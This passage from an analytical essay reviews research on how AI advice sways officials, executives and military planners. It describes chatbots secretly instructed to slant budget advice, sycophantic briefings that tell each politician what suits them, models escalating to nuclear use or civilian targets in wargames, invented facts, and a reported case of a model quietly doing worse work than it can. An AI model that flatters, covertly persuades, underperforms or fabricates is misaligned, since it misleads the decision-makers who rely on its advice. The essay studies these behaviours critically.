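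These caseworkers do not decide claims, but they are fairly similar to the staff of the ministry that pays child benefit. The rules answer questions about eligibility, so the caseworkers' organisation could find out whether they trust the chatbot too much or too little. A minister reading a memo on whether to raise the benefit has no set of correct answers to check it against.

Numerical forecasts allow a finer measure of influence, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks, saw advice and then revised them. When people saw forecasts from both an organisation's official AI and a personal AI, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. For example, someone who expected 100 planning applications and saw two forecasts of 130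 would settle on about 120.

The organisation's AI also erred in the opposite direction to offset the personal AI's mistakes. This reduced the average error but did not remove it, partly because the correction was based on the assumption that people would ignore their own first estimates, which they didn't. A finance ministry whose officials privately consult a chatbot would have the same difficulty. To correct for the chatbot's influence, the ministry would need to know whether officials consulted it and how much weight they gave its advice. In the experiment, some people never tried to get the personal AI's advice when doing so took an extra step.

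### Advice with a deliberate slant

Another way to measure influence is to give different people opposing advice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing money among four public services. Each person proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some chatbots to favour liberal positions and others conservative ones.

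The largest changes came when people talked to a chatbot that opposed their own party's views. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

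The last figure for Republicans is small enough to be due to chance, but the others are substantial for one short conversation. In a city with a billion dollars to divide, 6.6 percentage points is $66 million. Participants who recognised the chatbot's bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. About half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so many wanted a recommendation and not just facts.

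The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model, and a newer one might be more persuasive. On the other hand, the participants had nothing to lose by moving a few percentage points of spending, while a real mayor has a finance department, a council that must pass the budget and voters who will notice if a police station closes.

AI advice also changes people's choices when there is a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade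 also changed people's choices, but by less.

In contrast, the chatbots that Maier and colleagues tested did not change donations, even though they shared more facts than the human advisers and more often stated an opinion and gave reasons for it. This may be because a donation depends mostly on what the donor cares about, while someone choosing between two unfamiliar funds is unsure of the facts. If so, AI advice might have less effect on whether a minister wants to reduce child poverty than on which policy the minister thinks would reduce it.

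Comparing averages can also hide influence. If a chatbot persuades half its users to give £10 more and the other half to give £10 less, every donation changes but the average does not. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured the spread of choices, and found that talking to the model narrowed it by 0.22 standard deviations. In a cabinet, that could mean fewer ministers arguing for an unusual option, even if the typical minister's view hardly changed.

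### Executives, officers and ministers

Few experiments have involved people who make strategic decisions for a living. Harvard Business Review reported one in 2025 with more than 300 managers and executives, who saw a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT while others talked to their peers, and everyone forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their final forecasts were less accurate than those of the people who had talked to peers.

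This experiment is good evidence that a short conversation with a chatbot can change an experienced person's judgement, but weaker evidence that the change is usually for the worse. The executives all forecast the price of the same share, Nvidia, and optimistic forecasts would have looked wise if it had risen more. Everyone also received some kind of advice, so the experiment compares consulting ChatGPT with talking to peers, not with thinking alone.

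Military researchers have studied fairly senior officers, but mostly by asking for their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic-level decisions. These officers are much closer to war planning than West Point cadets are. But trusting AI may not mean being influenced by it, as it did not for Maier's donors.

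Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary adults in their own experiment. Identifying aircraft is a job for relatively junior personnel, they argue, and senior leaders have not had decades of experience with AI that would make them respond differently. This is reasonable for aircraft, but a foreign minister deciding whether to send an ultimatum has at least three things that the participants lacked:

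- Staff can check the memo's sources and ask what it left out.
- Rivals, such as the defence ministry, may benefit from finding fault with it.
- The minister can usually take more than ten seconds.

Suppose a bad recommendation would sway 20% of people who read it alone. If a minister's staff catch half of the resulting errors and rival ministries catch half of the rest, the bad advice changes the final decision only 5% of the time. An experiment on individuals would then overstate its influence by a factor of four.

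The same institutions can also increase AI's influence. A minister may doubt a chatbot but trust a memo signed by a respected official, without knowing that a model supplied the main idea. If the official's colleagues consult the same model, they may repeat its mistakes instead of catching them. Ministers often have little time to check advice, especially when they must approve dozens of items at one meeting. A powerful critic can also block a good recommendation as easily as a bad one. There is no strong evidence on which of these effects is larger.

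### Did a chatbot set the US tariffs?

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, with separate rates for dozens of countries. People outside government soon worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, and found that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. If the formula came from one of those chatbots, it would be one of the most consequential pieces of AI advice so far.

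The administration gave its own account. The Office of the US Trade Representative said it had calculated the tariff needed to balance trade with each country, and published this formula:

tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε measures how strongly demand for imports responds to their price, and φ is the share of a tariff passed on to that price. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, citing economic research. Their product is 1, so they drop out and leave the trade deficit divided by imports. The government then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%. If the United States buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $40 billion, the formula gives 60% and the tariff is 30%. A White House spokesman denied that the calculation was simply the deficit divided by imports, but the formula he posted simplifies to that ratio.

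The published method does not mention AI, though an official who had used a chatbot might well leave that out. But the match between the chatbots' answers and the published formula is weaker evidence of chatbot use than it looks. Anyone who wants a single tariff rate that grows with a country's trade surplus might choose the deficit divided by imports, and models learn from text written by people who think about tariffs. The observers also questioned the chatbots after the rates were public, when they knew what answer they were looking for.

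How strongly the match suggests that officials relied on a chatbot depends on how likely they were to choose the formula without one. Suppose that before seeing the formula, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that officials relied on a chatbot for it. Suppose also that a chatbot would give this formula 90% of the time. If officials working without one would have chosen it 60% of the time, the match raises the 20% only to 27%. If they would have chosen it 5% of the time, the match raises it to 82%. Nobody knows the actual rate for officials working without a chatbot, and testing more chatbots cannot reveal it.

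Even a saved conversation with a chatbot would not fully show how much it changed the tariff decision. If Trump had already decided on high tariffs, the chatbot could only have influenced how the rates varied between countries. That could still matter a great deal to a poor country that faces a high rate because it buys few American goods. According to AlgorithmWatch, the chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks, so if officials did use one, they took the formula and ignored the warnings.

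AI's influence on a decision is easier to trace when the prompt survives. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* describes how reviewers of US National Endowment for the Humanities grants gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience", and a study of how the plastics industry had influenced local policy. Its whole explanation for flagging the study was "#DEI".

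Strange mistakes like these are better evidence of AI influence than a formula that a person might have written. An official reading the plastics proposal without AI would be unlikely to see any connection with diversity. If the study lost its funding on that ground, ChatGPT's output was probably the reason. For a grant that was openly about diversity, the reviewers might have reached the same conclusion without ChatGPT. Even a complete set of prompts and answers would therefore not show how many decisions ChatGPT changed.

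### Measuring AI-written text

Most official decisions leave documents but no record of prompts. Researchers can estimate how much of a large body of text came from AI models, because models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 5% of sentences written by a model. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in a ministry's reports, then about 10% of those sentences probably came from a model, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Combining many words makes the estimate more reliable.

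Using this kind of method, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models had written or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. For corporate press releases, the figure was up to 24%. Such estimates work only for large collections, because one unusual word in a single document proves very little. They also become less accurate as people pick up phrases from models. An MP who says "I rise to speak" in the House of Commons may have used a chatbot, or may have heard the phrase in other MPs' speeches.

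The larger problem is that the share of text written by AI does not measure influence. A press release normally announces a decision that somebody has already made, so a model could write all of it without changing the decision. A minister might get the idea for a new tax from a chatbot and explain it to the cabinet in her own words. The resulting paper would contain no AI text, although the policy would not exist without the chatbot. Similarly, an official who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft may still keep its recommendation.

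Nobody has published an estimate of the share of consequential decisions that AI advice changes in government, the armed forces or business. The 2% and 5% in the example are only illustrations. Experiments give rates for particular tasks, but multiplying those rates by the number of users would not give a total, because forecasting Nvidia's share price is too different from deciding on sanctions. Pozniak and Sania point out that the effects of a diplomatic decision may take years to appear and can seldom be traced to one choice. They also note that governments and suppliers have reasons to keep the most sensitive uses secret.

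A government could measure part of the effect of AI advice on its own decisions. It could have ministers record which option they favour before they read an AI memo, then compare that with what they decide. For routine decisions, it could give AI analysis to a random selection of teams and compare their choices with those of the other teams. This second method would also capture the effect of having AI draw up the shortlist of options, as long as the teams without AI drew up their own. It would not work for a border crisis, which happens once and has one foreign minister, so there is no second group to compare.

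## How good is the advice, and how does it go wrong?

In blind comparisons, experts now sometimes prefer AI-written documents to human ones. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 experts rated data management plans, which US medical researchers write to explain how they will store and share their data. Each expert judged a version by a GPT model, one by Meta's Llama and a human-written sample from the National Institutes of Health. They preferred the GPT plans to the human ones by almost a standard deviation, and rated the Llama and human plans about equally. Only three of the 21 recognised the GPT version as AI-written.

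A data plan recommends what to do, as a strategy memo does, but it follows a standard outline, which makes it easier for a model to write. GDPval, a test that OpenAI announced in September 2025, covers a wider range of work. Its tasks come from professionals who have an average of 14 years' experience and work in 44 occupations. According to *GDPval Benchmark Design*, graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. CoinGeek reported that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or drew against the professional in 47% of tasks.

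Models have improved a good deal since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor. The best models would probably now beat professionals in more than half of GDPval's comparisons, though scores on one test do not translate directly into scores on another.

Policy advice has had less testing of this kind. In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo asked two panels of retired senior public servants to judge briefing notes written by a language model, by a person, and by a model with a human editor. Only one panel knew that AI was involved. The model's notes were not useful by themselves, although the panels thought they could supplement an analyst's work. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but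 the design is worth repeating.

### What a rating measures

A rating records how good a document looks to a knowledgeable reader. This is useful because experts often notice an invented regulation or a missing cost. But the retired officials could not see what would have happened if a minister had followed each note. If ten former ambassadors all believe the neighbour in the border crisis is bluffing, an AI memo based on that belief will seem sound to them. If the belief is wrong, adding more ambassadors who share it will not make the rating more accurate.

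Experts may also reward writing that is hard to fault because it says little. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared model-written and human assessments of academic research. The models were more positive and focused on broad qualities such as originality and rigour, while human reviewers more often pointed to concrete problems. Gemini wrote of one paper that "some limitations prevent it from reaching the highest level", which is true of most good papers. A memo that tells a minister to proceed cautiously and keep all options open is just as vague.

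### Simulated wars

Much of the concern about AI's strategic judgement began with two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues let language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The models tended to escalate suddenly, in rare cases as far as nuclear war. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, had not had the training on human feedback that chatbots normally receive. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they changed their choices when details of the scenario changed.

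In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether ordinary users could reduce the problem. They reran Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and tried adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

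| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last of these instructions, nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

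Their results show that escalation in these games is not a fixed property of a model. But they tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so an adviser that always recommended surrender would have scored very well. The results also mean that whoever writes a ministry's standard instructions to its AI system can make the advice much more or less warlike with a single sentence, and a minister reading the memo would probably never see that sentence.

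The problem has not simply disappeared in more capable models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in the field. Sides reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two came from a rule that occasionally turned a nuclear action into a more extreme one by accident. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions.

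GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in scenarios without a deadline, and it lost all four of its games there against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious.

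The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory on that turn, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. In some scenarios, the model was also told that its opportunity might not come again. A person playing to win under these rules might use nuclear weapons too, since no real people would die.

### From playing a leader to advising one

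Playing a leader is a different job from advising one. Payne's models played characters, including a premier with a taste for dramatic gestures, and their choices took effect without anyone's approval. A foreign minister's adviser can offer several options and explain the risks of each, and the minister can reject them all.

Payne's results apply more directly to planning, because some military software uses AI agents to play the enemy. If the simulated enemy never makes concessions, every plan that depends on a concession will fail in rehearsal. The foreign minister's staff might then drop the offer of talks because the simulation wrongly showed that the enemy would not withdraw.

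Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models what a state should do in each of 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

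The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because his games involved about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest probably comes from the rules, the roles and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

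The recommendations were also unstable, which a minister who asks only once would not see. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 11%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in one answer and no escalation at all in another, when asked the same question with the options in a different order.

Consistent advice is not necessarily good advice either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, giving the same answer five times for 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. A model that is cautious in one area may not be cautious in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it was less willing to cooperate on arms control than five of the other seven models.

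Some of this apparent stubbornness came from the multiple-choice format. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. The benchmark has no human answers to the same scenarios, so it cannot show whether the models are more or less aggressive than the officials they might advise.

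### Who is asking, and who said it

Good advice should change when the relevant facts change and stay the same when they do not. In AlgorithmWatch's small test, changing the politician reversed the briefings' verdict on the evidence, so they seem to fail the second requirement.

In that test, a policy analyst asks for help answering two emails about AI regulation before a parliamentary hearing. The office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, fears that large firms will entrench their power without strong rules. The office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, fears that sweeping rules will burden smaller firms. Both want to know what the evidence most strongly supports. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution, with "Medium confidence" both times.

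This looks like sycophancy, but the emails contained each politician's concerns as well as a name, so the party label may not have caused the reversal. The prompt also asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. But an official might well write such a prompt, since some government guidance recommends telling the chatbot who a briefing is for. If the evidence on regulation is mixed, the model should have told both offices so.

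In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate the strength of an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. The model rated it 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to have said this.

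Doubting the attribution is sensible, but the question was about the strength of the argument, which does not depend on who made it. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded a former opponent. An official could therefore assume that the model was impressed by an unlikely ally when it was suspicious of one, and correct for the wrong bias.

AlgorithmWatch did not measure how often such changes happen. Similar swaps sometimes made no difference, and some answers included a note that the model had been prompted to support a particular view.

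Larger tests have found related effects. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding a prestigious affiliation, such as MIT or Google DeepMind, to one of the options cut the accuracy of models' recommendations by up to 32.5%. Signs of popularity, such as many stars on the software site GitHub, cut it by 8% to 25.5%. A ministry that asks a model to rank bids from suppliers might want to remove the suppliers' names first.

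In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. They also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning about the same crisis in Japanese than in English.

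### The same strategy for every company

Business advice has the opposite fault. It stays the same when the facts change. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave models choices that companies commonly face. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models' answers mostly favored standing out from competitors over selling a cheap standard product, using technology to help workers over using it to replace them, and long-term growth over short-term results.

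*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an experiment with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and 15,000 simulations. Rewording the question or asking for the pros and cons often made little difference to the answers. The researchers blame the training text, in which words like "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" does not.

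A fixed preference for long-term investment may be right for most companies. It is a flaw only where the details of a case should have changed the answer, for example if a firm would run out of cash within three months. The preference would be particularly harmful if competitors all followed it. If five furniture makers each took a model's advice to become the premium brand, they would compete for the same customers and none would stand out.

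Some business decisions have a best answer that can be calculated, and models can get those wrong too. Suppose a canteen buys sandwiches for £1, sells them for £4 and throws away the leftovers, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best order is 75 sandwiches, because that gives a (4 − 1)/4, or 75%, chance of covering demand. People tend to order too close to the average of 50. They also order more after a busy day, even when each day's demand is independent of the last.

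*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that models made the first mistake as people do and the second to a greater degree than people. Simpler models sometimes did better than more complex ones. A manager could catch these errors with a calculator, but the same overreaction to recent events would be much harder to spot in advice on whether to enter a new market.

### Countries and the laws of war

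Models also give different advice to different countries. A 2025 benchmark with the same lead author as the nuclear one tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, the models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or the United Kingdom. In the 2026 nuclear scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike least often for the United States (about 10%) and most often for North Korea (31%).

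The two benchmarks used different models and offered different options, so both results may be right. They suggest that nobody should assume a model has one general bias for or against a country. Jensen and colleagues warn that a difference between countries may be reasonable. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When the models advised China, a quarter of the answers in a sample mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

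*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models showed stronger biases than smaller ones about politicians, countries and companies. Training models to follow instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Some bad recommendations would also be illegal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war between six countries. In each, one model controlled all six countries, and each country chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included attacks on hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas, which international humanitarian law forbids armed forces to target.

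All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations. Llama 3.1 did so in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. These rates did not clearly differ between wars set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea. The attacks also became more harmful as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

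Attacks on civilian targets were a small part of what the models did. Even Llama averaged only 3.5 such attacks in a simulation with up to 252 actions, and all three models are now old. A lawyer reviewing a list of proposed targets would also immediately remove a refugee camp. But the models attacked targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, about 15 to 17 times per simulation. The law sometimes permits those attacks, depending on the expected military gain and civilian harm, so a bad recommendation of this kind would be easier to miss.

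### Guessing

A minister needs to know when an adviser is unsure. A model that lacks a fact can flag the gap or make up a plausible answer, and an invented fact in a memo looks the same as a true one.

Suppose a briefing depends on 100 facts, and the model lacks 20 of them. If it marks all 20 as missing, an official can look them up. If it instead fills ten of the gaps with wrong guesses, the briefing will contain ten false statements with nothing to mark them.

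A developer's own score for this sort of error may measure something narrower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an internal test for hallucinations, or invented claims, down from 12.2% for the previous model. But the improvement OpenAI describes is in false claims about the model's own abilities, which is little evidence of how often it invents facts about a neighbouring country's army.

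A test for guessing needs questions with known answers, so nobody can score a model's guesses about another government's intentions without knowing those intentions. Esken's and Merz's offices both received "Medium confidence", which suggests that a model's stated confidence may not help much. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that a model can do worse work than it can without saying so.

### Several models, one mistake

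A ministry could ask a second model to check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and concluded that the three models were in effect one forecaster with some random variation. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together.

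That overstates the case, because good forecasters' errors are also correlated. If two advisers both correctly give an event a 70% chance, both will be 30 points too low if it happens and 70 points too high if it does not, even though neither made a mistake. The high correlation therefore partly reflects events that would have surprised anyone.

A stronger sign of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A ministry that averaged their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high. The models were also much less accurate than the combined forecasts of people on Metaculus, the prediction website that supplied the questions. Newer models may overestimate less and be more accurate.

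Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of surprising events, because each question has a fixed answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. In cases where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time in one pair and 2% of the time in another.

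The choice of the second model is therefore very important. Suppose each of two models gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and whenever both are wrong they give the same answer. At 47%, they would share about 13 wrong answers, so comparing their answers would miss nearly two-thirds of the first model's mistakes. At 2%, they would share only about one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have more errors in common when they come from the same developer, share an underlying design, or are individually more accurate. A ministry that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get better answers from each, but a less independent second opinion.

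## Which parts of AI advice can be tested?

The foreign minister still faces troops on the border and asks an AI system whether to impose sanctions on the neighbouring country. It replies with a ten-page memo recommending a freeze on the assets of 80 companies there. No checker can confirm that this is the right decision, but officials can test many of the dozens of smaller claims in the memo.

| Part of the memo | Example | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
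|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The neighbour sells 40% of its fertiliser to the minister's country | Trace the figure to its source | Whether the source is right, and which facts are missing |
| Forecasts | With sanctions, there is a 30% chance of withdrawal within six months | Score a long run of similar forecasts | Rare events, and options the minister rejects |
| Legal and budget limits | No affordable plan would cost the neighbour more | A certificate or a logical proof | Whether the formal version matches the law and the economy |
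| Options and arguments | Sanctions are more promising than mediation | Debate, critique or expert review | Whether the most convincing argument is correct |
| Value judgments | Putting pressure on the neighbour is worth higher food prices | None | How much each goal matters |

### Tracing facts to their sources

US intelligence agencies already have rules that suit the first row. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources, so that readers can trace a statement to the report it came from. Directive 203 requires them to describe how good those sources are, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. An official can apply the same rules to the sanctions memo by opening the customs report it cites and looking for the 40% figure.

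Checking a random sample of the citations saves time but can miss a lot. If five of the memo's 100 citations are wrong, an official who checks 20 has a 68% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance falls to 20%, and that citation could be for the fertiliser figure on which the whole plan depends. It makes more sense to first check the facts that would change the recommendation, then sample the rest.

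A correctly cited claim may still be false, for example if a claim about a neighbouring country relies on a customs report from that country's own government. Three newspaper articles can also look like three independent sources when they all rely on the same official.

Source tracing also works poorly for the model's own conclusions. If the memo describes the neighbour's president as "under pressure from the army" and no cited report contains that judgment, an analyst cannot trace it to a source. Pfaff wrote in the CIA's journal that current tradecraft is not equipped to determine how agencies should validate a machine's judgments.

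### Keeping score of forecasts

Directive 203 also assigns numerical ranges to common expressions of probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, so an evaluator can later score a forecast that uses the word.

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared the probabilities in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater for forecasts that mattered more to policy. A ministry that knows its analysts are underconfident can correct for it, and Mandel and Barnes showed that such a correction substantially reduced the problem.

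AI systems now have forecasting records too. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 on the Brier score, the squared-difference loss described earlier. The institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

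According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

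Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific:

- The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although they do better in teams.
- Many questions are unlike those that decision-makers ask. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.
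- AI systems may be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

The third objection applies to people as well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had seen, and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. For the minister, the worry is that forecasters may have no price to copy, because no market sets one on whether freezing the assets of 80 companies will make the neighbour withdraw its troops.

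Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving a team of ten professional forecasters the same new questions as the bots. It hides the professionals' answers so the bots cannot copy them. The table shows the average score of a team of leading bots against the professionals, where zero means both did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
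| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, is the newest result, and it shows that the professionals' lead over the bots is far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had said that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin", but that describes 2025 better than 2026. The best professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

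On ordinary questions whose answers become known within months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. A ministry could use such a system today to estimate next month's grain price or the chance that a neighbouring country's parliament will pass its budget, then check the estimates against what happened. It would not need staff to write the questions, since researchers have had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and look up the answers months later with about 95% accuracy.

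A faster way to build a record is to ask a model about events that have already happened. The results can be misleading because information about the outcomes may leak into the model's training data or research. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus does not accept such tests as conclusive evidence that bots match superforecasters.

### From short questions to sanctions

The memo's forecast is conditional, because it concerns what will happen if the minister imposes sanctions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. New tests are under way.

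Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell the minister how sanctions would affect the risk of war. Suppose crises are equally likely to be severe or mild. Governments impose sanctions in 90% of severe crises and 10% of mild ones. War follows 20% of severe crises and 2% of mild ones, whether or not there are sanctions. An accurate forecaster would give an 18.2% chance of war if a government imposes sanctions and 3.8% if it doesn't, even though sanctions have no effect on war in this example. The forecasts differ because governments impose sanctions more often in severe crises.

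A forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing crises that are alike in other ways, and an AI system can work through far more combinations than a person. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether that works. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what that decision caused. A ministry can't replay a real border crisis, but the experiment could at least show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to causal ones.

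Rare events are also hard to score. Suppose the memo gives sanctions a 1% chance of leading to war, and the true figure is 3%. Under the Brier score, this mistake adds an average of 0.0004 (0.02²) to the adviser's loss. Giving a budget vote a 50% chance when the true figure is 60% adds 0.01, 25 times as much. An adviser could therefore have an excellent record while regularly underestimating the risk of war by two-thirds.

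Waiting for more cases adds evidence very slowly. Even if the ministry faced 50 comparable crises and none led to war, the evaluator would learn only a little, not enough to conclude that the adviser is safe. That result would have a 61% chance if the true risk of war were 1% per crisis, and a 22% chance if it were 3%.

Forecasts about distant events are also hard to test. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 near-term questions that had settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This result can't show which group is right about the rest of the century.

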